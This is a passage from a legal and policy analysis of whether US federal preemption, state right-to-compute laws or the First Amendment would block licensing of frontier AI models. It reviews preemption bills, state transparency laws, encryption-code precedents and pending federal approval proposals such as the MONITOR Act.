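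The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that some critics considered a ban of this kind unconstitutional under the rule against giving orders to states. Their argument was reasonable because the moratorium did not replace state rules for developers with federal ones. But a court could have read it as giving companies a right to build and sell AI free of state regulation, much as the airline act freed fares from state control. The moratorium would probably have survived on that reading, though stating the right explicitly would have been safer.

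Under the Senate's Byrd rule, a budget bill that needs only a simple majority may not include provisions that have little to do with the budget. The Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the ten-year moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Under this version, a state could still have licensed AI models if it gave up the money. Negotiators later offered to shorten the moratorium to five years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

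On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that pursued the same goal. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy. It also directed White House advisers to propose a preemption statute to Congress, an implicit admission that the order alone could not preempt state laws.

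The task force has to persuade a judge like any other litigant, and neither of its main arguments would work well against a state license. One is that existing federal regulations preempt the state law, but a state license would have little to conflict with because no federal regulation sets general conditions for releasing a frontier model.

The task force can also argue that the state is interfering with interstate commerce, which the Constitution restricts even where Congress has not acted. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on how farmers house pigs whose meat is sold in the state, although nearly all of those farmers worked elsewhere. A California license for models sold there would look similar if it treated local and outside developers alike.

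The order also called for help from two independent agencies. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. Its chairman had already suggested using a statute that stops states from prohibiting telecommunications services, but selling access to a model is not normally such a service. The Federal Trade Commission was to issue a policy statement explaining how its ban on deceptive practices applies to AI. Such a statement sets out the agency's view for companies, but courts do not treat it as binding law.

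The threat to withhold money had more force. The Commerce Department was to deny some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* says the funding program is worth $42.5 billion. According to Morrison Foerster, the Constitution requires such conditions to relate to the purpose of the money and to leave states a real choice. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, but in 2012 it called a threat to all of a state's Medicaid funding a "gun to the head".

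The executive branch also usually needs Congress's permission to attach new conditions to a grant, as the dispute over the 2017 sanctuary cities order showed. But federal appeals courts disagreed over whether the first Trump administration could withhold criminal justice money from sanctuary cities. Broadband Breakfast reported that the second Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws had stalled in the courts by June 2026.

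### The June draft and the July bill

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national AI standard. Its framework would let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, but said states should not regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner on a bipartisan preemption bill. Lori Trahan eventually joined him, and the Institute for Law & AI reports that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her.

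The Great American AI Act appeared as a discussion draft in early June. Section 121, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, would stop states from establishing, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the bar would expire three years after enactment and would not affect generally applicable laws, court-made remedies such as product liability, or laws on how people use and deploy AI.

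The draft would have stopped states from licensing the training of a model, but probably not from licensing its release. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), also from Trahan's office, lists "distribution" and "offering" among the activities that states could still regulate. A state could therefore have required companies to get approval before offering a frontier model to its residents.

A developer could reasonably have replied that a license regulates development in practice if officials approve only models that the company has trained and tested in a particular way. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state laws do not separate the two stages neatly, and it expected the distinction to be hardest to draw when a state required changes to a model before release. A court might have upheld a license that depended only on how the company controls access to a finished model, but struck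 down one that depended on the training data.

The draft also drew criticism from the opposite side. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The advocacy group Public Knowledge also objected to the preemption clause. According to Trahan's office, the sponsors responded by narrowing the clause to the catastrophic risks that their federal rules would address, and Public Knowledge then backed the bill.

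Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would bar states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. Licensing falls under the audit area, which includes any requirement that a developer obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" as a condition of developing, training or releasing a model, so a state could not avoid the bar by calling its license a registration.

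Putting licensing under audits creates a small risk for developers, because that area covers assessments by "a person other than its developer". A state could argue that its licensing agency is not a "person", because courts usually presume that the word excludes governments in federal statutes. The developer could answer that the disclosures area refers to "any State, member of the public, or other person", which implies that a state is a person. The developer would probably win, but the sponsors could have removed the doubt by listing licensing separately.

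The bar on approvals also applies only to requirements related to catastrophic risks, so a state could require a license to prevent fraud or discrimination. Such a license might still keep a dangerous model off the market. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants that federal regulators were willing to license, because federal law reserved only radiation safety to the federal government and California had acted on economic grounds.

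The table compares how the three proposals would treat some imagined state rules.

| State rule | 2025 moratorium (first version) | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| License to train a model, because of catastrophic risk | Blocked | Blocked | Probably blocked |
| License to release a model, because of catastrophic risk | Blocked | Probably allowed | Probably blocked |
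| License to release a model, to protect children | Blocked | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Approval before state agencies may buy a model | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |
| Length of the bar | Ten years | Three years | No end date |

A large state could use its purchasing to impose something close to a license. California, for example, might refuse to buy from any developer that released a model without the state's approval. The developer could still sell to everyone else but would lose a large customer. The condition would be easier to defend legally if it applied only to the models the state bought, since section 9 preserves state procurement rules but does not address using procurement to control other sales.

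Lawsuits could have a similar effect. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If a state won such an order under an ordinary consumer protection law, the developer would need to satisfy the court before continuing, even though no statute required a license. Section 9 preserves generally applicable laws only if they "do not target" AI developers. OpenAI could argue that a general law loses this protection when a state uses it to obtain special conditions on AI development.

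Unlike the bill's clause on federal emergency orders, Section 9 gives developers no special right to sue, so they would rely on the ordinary defenses against a preempted law. The section is also politically weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the bill an improvement on the June draft but still treated its preemption of state safeguards as controversial.

### Where preemption stood in December 2026

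Hashim and colleagues report that by early December the main proposals had dropped the idea of displacing stronger state laws. They cite Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, and call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. The three had released an outline on 19 November, which Jacobs's office called sweeping and bipartisan.

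These bills would set a federal minimum, so California could still require a license even if Congress chose audits and emergency orders instead. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, a developer might need approval from both the Commerce Department and a state. Opponents of licensing would therefore gain much less from the revised proposals than from the July bill.

Preemption could still return as part of a bargain, because a bill without it gives Obernolte less of what he first wanted. But Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and the 99 to 1 vote of July 2025 shows that many Republicans dislike broad limits on state power. A narrow clause that forbids only state licenses might attract more support than another moratorium, because it would still allow disclosure rules and lawsuits.

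### What California, New York and Illinois require

No state required a license for frontier models in December 2026. Three states have laws aimed specifically at these models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute.

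Under all three laws, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The developer writes these documents itself, and no official has to approve them before the release.

The developer must also report serious safety incidents. If a company discovers on 1 March that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights and that people have been injured as a result, California normally gives it 15 days to report, until 16 March, while New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours, by 4 March. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states. A company that files late has broken the law, but it does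 not lose its right to offer the model.

The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Illinois also requires audits by outside experts. A critical audit could embarrass a developer or give the state evidence for an enforcement case, but the law does not require a favorable audit before release.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep current information about their ownership and business on file with a state agency. This is the part of the state laws closest to licensing because it resembles registration. It doesn't let officials refuse a release, but a ban that used the Administrative Procedure Act's broad definition of "license" might forbid the requirement.

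The federal proposals would have treated these laws quite differently. Trahan's office said the June draft would "federalize" the three laws, but the draft's wording could have preempted all three, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would have replaced the state rules with similar federal ones, which state attorneys general could help enforce.

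The July bill's effect on existing state rules depended on the word "new". If it meant created after the bill became law, the California, New York and Illinois rules would have survived. But the bill also barred states from enforcing new obligations, which suggests that it covered existing laws and that "new" meant anything beyond the federal requirements. A future state license would have counted as new under either reading.

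A bar on state licensing alone might pass more easily because it would displace no frontier law now in force. But it would leave in place the patchwork of different state rules that much of the industry's complaint is about. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists avoiding a patchwork among the July bill's aims. The bill's sponsors therefore combined a bar on licenses that no state requires with limits on existing disclosure laws, and those limits drew most of the opposition.

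### Montana's right to compute

A state can also limit its own power to regulate computing. In 2025, Montana passed the first "right to compute" law, which requires state and local restrictions on computing to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. The act defines computing resources to include software and machine learning, and it defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means.

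Suppose a Montana agency forbids companies to offer frontier models to Montanans without its approval, relying on a general power to protect consumers. A developer that sues under the act must first show that the rule restricts the use of a computing resource. This is easy if the rule covers training, since training consists of running software on computers. It is slightly harder if the rule covers release, but the developer could point out that the rule stops customers from using the model and stops the company from using its own servers to provide it.

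The agency then has to identify a compelling interest. Preventing a biological attack or the collapse of a hospital network would surely qualify, but protecting local software firms from competition would not. Most frontier licenses would meet this requirement, because their supporters usually justify them by citing the risk of mass casualties.

Necessity is much harder for a single state to prove. If a company offers the model through an API, it can block users in Montana, but an attacker can still use the model from Idaho against a hospital in Billings. If the company publishes the weights elsewhere, anyone in Montana can download them within hours. The agency would have to show that its license reduced the danger anyway, perhaps because companies would rather delay a release everywhere than leave out one state. Montana, with about 1.1 million people, would struggle to prove that. California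 would have a better case under the same test because it is a far larger market and several leading developers are based there.

Even with evidence of necessity, the agency would have to explain why milder measures would not be enough, such as an outside audit, advance notice, a published safety report or a court order to stop a dangerous release. A license for every frontier model, with no deadline for a decision, would almost certainly fail. A license would have better odds if it covered only downloadable models that had failed a particular test for weapons assistance, and if it was granted automatically unless officials refused within 30 days. The Montana law therefore sets a demanding standard for licenses but does not ban them.

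The greater weakness of Montana's right-to-compute act is that it is an ordinary statute. If the legislature passed a licensing law for frontier models, a developer could not defeat it by citing the earlier act, because a court would apply the later and more specific law. The act would help the developer only if the new law were ambiguous, by giving judges a reason to read it narrowly. For now the act mainly restrains agencies, counties and cities, but a legislature is the body most likely to create such a license.

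A state constitutional amendment would bind the legislature as well. In Montana, legislators can propose one with two-thirds of their combined membership, or 100 of 150 votes, and the voters must then approve it. A court could then strike down a licensing statute that failed the test, and the legislature could not remove the protection without going back to the voters. It would also need their approval to fix the amendment if judges read "demonstrably necessary" so strictly that the state could not act against a dangerous model.

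In 2025, New Hampshire legislators proposed a constitutional amendment creating a right to compute. Amendments there need three-fifths of each chamber and then two-thirds of the voters, so the proposal was much harder to pass than Montana's act. Ohio legislators proposed a statute that year. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates model bills among conservative state legislators, has also adopted a version.

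Even a state constitutional right to compute protects developers only from the state that adopts it and that state's local governments. Federal law would override it, so a Montana amendment could not protect a company from the MONITOR Act. The amendment also could not help a San Francisco developer avoid a California licensing requirement. That developer would need an amendment to California's constitution, an act of Congress that preempted the requirement, or a court ruling that the requirement violated the federal Constitution.

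## Whether the First Amendment already forbids licensing

Under the First Amendment, Congress may make no law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". Courts apply the same rule to the president, federal agencies and the states. If the amendment forbids licensing AI models, opponents of licensing don't need Congress or the president to act, and no statute can lift the ban. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether an AI model is speech. Existing cases suggest that judges would strike down a licensing process that was slow, open-ended or based on the opinions in a model's output, but would probably allow a quick review for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

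### Prior restraints and the Freedman safeguards

English printers needed a government license until 1695, and the memory of that system shaped American law. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, questions whether the First Amendment protects what chatbots write, yet even its account of free speech at the founding begins with freedom from prior restraints. Judges fear these restrictions imposed before publication more than later punishment because the public may never see the work. A censor whose job is to find harm also has little reason to approve a doubtful case.

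Some prior restraints target particular content. In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused. Under the standard Mark and Scher take from that case, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to get such an order. In 1979 a federal judge did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

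A licensing scheme instead makes everyone apply, whether or not officials object to what they plan to publish. Courts accept some of these schemes if the rules limit officials' discretion and delay. The leading case on delay is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a theater in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The state conceded that the censors would have approved it, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. It let states keep licensing films, but held that a censor must either approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time. In court, the censor has to prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film, and the judge has to decide promptly.

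The requirements are looser if officials don't look at content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit rule for large gatherings in parks without requiring the city to go to court. Such a rule still needs clear standards and a way to challenge a refusal. The requirements for AI licensing therefore depend largely on whether testing a model for safety is more like reviewing a film's content or scheduling a rally.

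### Encryption software in the 1990s

For decades the US government treated strong encryption as a military technology and required a license to export it. In the 1990s it counted posting a program on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department told him he needed a license.

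In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations, so the license requirement was a prior restraint. The requirement also failed the Freedman test because officials had almost unlimited discretion, an application referred to the president had no deadline, and courts could not meaningfully review a refusal.

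The ruling is not binding, however, because the full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. The panel had also limited its reasoning to source code as cryptographers use it, and added that much other software is surely not expressive.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department said he needed no license to export a printed book chapter containing a program, but needed one to export the same program in electronic form. A trial judge held that the code was a functional device outside the First Amendment's protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court disagreed, calling source code "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". But the court added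 that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The court then sent the case back because the rules had changed, so it never decided whether the license requirement was lawful. Its decision binds federal courts in only four states.

Later judges have given more weight to what software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against posting it. A year earlier, the same court had decided a case closer to AI licensing, *CFTC v. Vartuli*, which Mark and Scher also cite. A company sold software that signaled when to buy and sell currency futures, and the government required the company to register as a trading adviser. The court upheld the requirement because the company told customers to follow the signals without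 using their own judgment. People follow some AI outputs that way, but they read, question and reject many others.

### Source code and model weights

The source code for training or running a model is written by engineers for other engineers as well as for machines. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects this code, particularly in academic research. That protection would do little to stop licensing, because a government could require a license only for the weights.

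Mark and Scher argue that the weights are probably not protected because training produces them automatically, people do not discuss them number by number, and they instruct a machine instead of informing a reader. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architecture may be expressive while its elevator shafts and foundations are not. They also liken weights to machine-readable object code and read the Bernstein opinion as denying object code protection, but the panel left that question open because Snuffle's object code was not at issue.

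Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, likewise treats weights mainly as machine-readable instructions. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, reaches nearly the opposite result. He thinks algorithms get less protection because they are instructions for doing something, and courts have often let governments restrict instructions for making drugs or evading taxes. But he considers weights to be data that encode a vast body of human writing the developer chose and arranged, which in his view makes them speech in the same way as an anthology.

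Paradis responds well to the objection that nobody can read a model's weights. He points out that nobody can read the etchings on a CD either, but the First Amendment protects the music. He also argues that weights carry a point of view. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts, and people would have chosen that difference.

The CD comparison has limits, because a CD plays back a work that somebody chose to record. A language model produces whatever its users ask for, including text that its developer never imagined and would reject. The developer's choices about training data and values still seem expressive, as Paradis says, so a law that banned models with a conservative outlook would surely be unconstitutional. A law against releasing weights that can break into hospital networks is aimed at what the weights can do.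 Courts would probably treat weights as they have treated source code, giving some protection to what they express but allowing more regulation of what they do.

### Outputs and paid access

A model's outputs look more like speech than its weights do, since many are ordinary sentences, but it is harder to say whose speech they are. Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, but lists scholars who attribute them to the programmers, the company or even sufficiently complex AI systems. In the Lawfare article *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein point out that ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing. They conclude that such a system is a tool for expression, which gets weaker protection than expression itself.

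Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, bases the argument on the reader's rights, which avoids the need to identify a speaker. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. The foreign publisher's rights did not matter, because the addressee had a right to read it. Barthold argues that if Americans have a right to read Chinese state propaganda, they also have a right to read a chatbot's answer. On this argument, the government could not get around the reader's right by restricting the developer instead. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court threw out a bookseller's conviction partly because a law that made sellers liable for every book would leave the public with fewer books.

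Charging for access does not weaken this claim, since newspapers charge too. Customers may be able to bring a First Amendment case, which helps answer Dean Ball's question, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* (2026), about who outside the AI companies could do so. In 1976 consumers successfully challenged a Virginia law that stopped pharmacists from advertising drug prices. Legion, the legal software company that lost access to Fable 5, could have made a similar argument alongside its claims under export law.

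The right to receive information is a weaker argument against a rule that delays a model because of its abilities. Readers lose a tool for a while, but the government does not forbid any idea, and other models remain available. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein compare such a rule to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though protesters cannot burn effigies until it ends. Some of what customers buy is also not speech to anyone, such as the commands a model sends to shut down a hospital's computers.

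### Platforms, apps and chatbots since 2024

The Supreme Court has not ruled on AI models, but two of its recent decisions support different answers. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies remove or rank posts. The Court returned both cases to lower courts for more analysis, but it said that a company selecting other people's posts exercises editorial judgment, even if it uses algorithms to do so. Barthold and Paradis extend this reasoning to AI developers, who select training data and decide what a model will refuse. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered in a separate opinion whether the protection would shrink if a company left such decisions to an AI tool.

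In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court unanimously upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, but they accepted the government's aim of keeping data on 170 million American users away from China. The ruling helps supporters of licensing because the Court let Congress close a major channel of speech for security reasons unrelated to what anyone posted. But a foreign government's control of an app is a narrower ground for regulation than the abilities of every frontier model.

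In the best-known chatbot case, a boy killed himself after long exchanges with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case in 2025, writing that "Defendants fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." The judge ruled at an early stage and did not hold that chatbot outputs can never be speech. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

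xAI has sued over two state laws. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data. A federal judge declined to block it in March 2026, but cautioned that xAI might yet win, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. The case is now before a federal appeals court. If a court takes a free speech claim against a disclosure rule this seriously, it will probably also hear one against a license. In July xAI also challenged a Minnesota ban on technology that makes fake nude images of people. Techdirt, a technology news site, expects the law to fail because it is badly overbroad. That dispute, too, has reached an appeals court, where Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects a ruling on how much a company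 must know before it is liable. Neither case involves permission to release a model.

A developer can sometimes win without showing that its model is speech, because the First Amendment plainly protects a company's own criticism of officials. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Anthropic's "supply chain risk" label because officials had punished the company for disagreeing with the government, according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), by two lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes the same argument. The ban on retaliation offers some protection against de facto licensing, because officials may not hold back a model to punish its developer for what it has said. It would not have helped OpenAI with GPT-5.6 unless the company could show that officials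 meant to retaliate.

### Whether an approval rule could survive

Mark and Scher think approval rules could survive even if courts decide that models are speech. They expect courts to treat a license as an administrative restraint, which is lawful if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and requires the government to justify a refusal. Both support restricting dangerous models. Mark was a fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative when they wrote, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both AI safety groups.

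Mark and Scher then consider how closely judges would examine the rule, which depends on whether the safety test is neutral about content. If it is, the government needs only an important interest and a rule that fits it reasonably well, a standard known as intermediate scrutiny. Preventing a biological weapons attack would easily count as an important interest, since courts have accepted highway safety and saving energy. If the test is based on content, the government faces strict scrutiny and must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Mark and Scher believe the government could meet even this standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were planning an imminent attack.

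The best case against licensing combines Barthold's argument about readers with Paradis's argument about weights. Officials test a language model by reading its output and fail it if some of that text is dangerous, so the test depends on content. The rule therefore faces strict scrutiny, and requiring a license for every frontier model is too broad because most of each model's output is harmless. *Thomas v. Collins* (1945) is direct precedent against licensing speech. The Court reversed the punishment of a union leader who had addressed oil workers in Texas without the license the state required for recruiting members. Barthold stresses that the ruling also relied on the workers' right to hear the speech.

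Civil liberties groups add that the newness of the technology should not matter. Coleman (2026), testifying for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, told Kentucky legislators that AI is a tool people use to communicate and that the Constitution protects its design and use for that purpose. Byrne (2026), a lawyer who represents American companies against foreign internet regulators, makes the broader claim in *Who Aligns the Aligners?* that software development is protected expression unless the developer intends to commit or assist a crime. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits restrictions on publishing open models in particular.

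This case shows that a carelessly written license is vulnerable, but not that every license is unconstitutional. Paradis concedes that laws sometimes survive strict scrutiny when national security is at stake, and that lawmakers could still target hazardous capabilities. Byrne's rule is hard to reconcile with *Corley*, in which the court upheld a restriction on software because of the software's function.

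Mark and Scher are too confident about *Holder*, though. The Court stressed that the law covered only help given to or coordinated with particular foreign groups, and that Americans remained free to speak independently, whereas a license would restrict a model that anyone might use. *Holder* also suggests that judges would look closely at a safety test, because the Court applied demanding scrutiny once the forbidden help consisted of communicating a message. The first page of the paper's later version, Mark (2025), *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, more modestly calls the analysis a starting point.

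A license triggered by training compute ignores content, but compute is only a rough proxy for danger. One triggered by a hacking test fits the danger much better, but officials have to judge what the model writes. The hacking test is probably safer in court, because judges have accepted restrictions on code that does harm. A license that depended on a model's values would be much riskier. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the contents of the documents in which developers set out those values would conflict with the First Amendment.

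### A 60-day review put to the test

Suppose Congress forbids companies to release a frontier model until an agency approves it. The agency has 60 days to decide and may extend the review. It may refuse any model that poses an "unacceptable risk", and a failure to respond counts as refusal. A company that objects can sue, but must show that the agency acted unreasonably. A company applies for approval on 1 January 2027, hoping to release its model on 2 March.

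If a court applied the Freedman safeguards, this review would fail all of them. The agency can extend the 60-day period, which might be too long even without extensions. In 1968 the Supreme Court rejected a Chicago film ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days before the censor had to go to court. Testing a model takes longer than watching a film, so a court might allow more time, but the agency would have to explain why it needed 60 days when the June 2026 executive order gives officials up to 30. The company also has to bring the lawsuit and carry the burden of proof, and the judge has no deadline.

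The table shows how Congress could redesign the review without making the company wait longer than 60 days.

| Requirement | Original review | Redesigned review |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standard | "Unacceptable risk" | Listed abilities, such as breaking into hospital networks unaided |
| Short, fixed time | 60 days, with extensions | 30 days, after which silence permits release |
| Burden on the government | The company sues and must prove its case | The agency sues and must prove the danger |
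| Prompt court decision | No deadline | 30 more days, after which the company may release |

Under the new version, the agency must approve the model or go to court by 31 January. The judge then has until 2 March to decide. This timetable has some precedent in a 1971 case, in which the Supreme Court saved a customs law on obscene imports by reading deadlines into it. The government had 14 days to go to court, and a decision had to follow within 60 more. The agency could keep its test questions secret, but it would have to publish the abilities it tests for and roughly what level of each is too high. A classified threshold like the one in the June 2026 order would be hard to defend as a clear standard.

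Under the redesign, the judge would have a month to evaluate technical and perhaps classified evidence. If the court missed that deadline, the company could publish weights that nobody could recall. Congress could reduce this danger by letting the judge extend the hold on downloadable weights after a preliminary finding that the agency was likely to win.

If courts decided that a model was fully protected speech, the Freedman safeguards would not be enough. The agency would also need a constitutionally sufficient reason to refuse each model, just as Maryland's censors could permanently block only films that the First Amendment did not protect, such as obscene ones. If courts instead treated the test as neutral about content, Congress could use something closer to the original review, with a clearer standard and a firm deadline. Nobody knows which view will prevail, so *A First Amendment Approach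 to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) sensibly recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system for weights now.

A developer might be able to challenge a licensing law without first applying for a license. The Supreme Court allows this when a law gives officials unlimited discretion over expression. This is an advantage over most of the statutory bans, which a company can invoke only if Congress lets it sue. But the developer would have to persuade a judge that releasing a model is closely enough connected to expression.

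### Due process

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. These clauses mainly require fair procedure, usually notice, reasons and a chance to respond, and do not prevent a legislature from requiring licenses for a dangerous product. Even the right to fair procedure applies only if the company has a legal interest at stake. A developer that merely hopes to release a model may not have one, though its position is stronger if it already holds a license or has customers. Mark and Scher consider due process a minor obstacle to licensing, but advise legislators to define exactly when a developer becomes entitled to release its model.

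In an emergency, the government can sometimes act first and hold the hearing afterward. Anthropic could have argued in June that ninety minutes' notice and an unexplained security concern did not meet even this looser standard. If it had won, the government would have had to give it an explanation and a hearing, but officials could then have imposed the same restriction again.

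## American proposals that would require approval

Courts will face the First Amendment question only if a legislature passes a licensing law, and Congress had several proposals pending at the end of 2026. Most would let officials stop a dangerous model, but fewer would make every developer get permission first, the requirement that a ban on licensing would forbid.

### The 2023 proposals

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability, with the power to revoke licenses. That September Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who had chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri, its senior Republican, published a framework for a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. It covered sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models for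 high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would have to test its models before deployment, manage their risks and report harmful incidents.

Altman later turned against the idea. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous for the American lead. OpenAI's reaction to the GPT-5.6 delay a year later was similar, although the company complied. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, places OpenAI's early support for licensing in a period when governments were preoccupied with AI safety. Governments have since given more attention to investment and adoption. This political shift may partly explain Altman's reversal, but so may OpenAI's commercial position, since a license requirement would now delay products that earn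 a lot of revenue.

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill asks for less than their 2023 proposal. It would require developers to submit to testing but leave the design of a permanent system for later. It also covers fewer models. Its threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, which would exclude GPT-4, the model the senators used as their example in 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train.

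### The risk evaluation bill of 2025

Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025 with one Democratic co-sponsor, according to the American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. Testers would attack a model to look for weaknesses, and outside evaluators could take part. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) adds that the program would examine a model's training data and weights.

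Accounts of the bill differ on whether a model must pass the program's tests before release. Nextgov reports that a developer could not sell a system until it met the bill's safety criteria, which would amount to a licensing requirement. ObjectSecurity, a security company, says the developer need only comply with the program's obligations before deployment. The second account fits the bill's wording better, because the obligations are to take part in the program and to give the department what it requests, including code, training data and weights. A developer that did both could apparently release a model that had done badly in the tests.

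However, the bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests. If the department decided that a developer had not "taken part" until testing was complete, a shortage of testers could keep a model off the market for months without the department ever refusing it. A developer that released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

Mandatory testing does not have to be a licensing requirement. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* commented on a blueprint that would require the Commerce Department's AI center to evaluate each frontier model before release. The blueprint would not create a license, because the center could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the center missed its deadline. One weakness, the institute points out, is that the requirement would be only as effective as the center's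 staff and tools allow.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill might still lead to permanent federal oversight. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for such oversight, based on what the bill's program had learned. According to the bill's text on Congress.wiki, the program would also have to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Congress would have to pass another law to put any of these proposals into effect.

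### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, the clearest licensing proposal of the group, on 3 December 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff describes the aim as overseeing the most advanced and most dangerous AI development.

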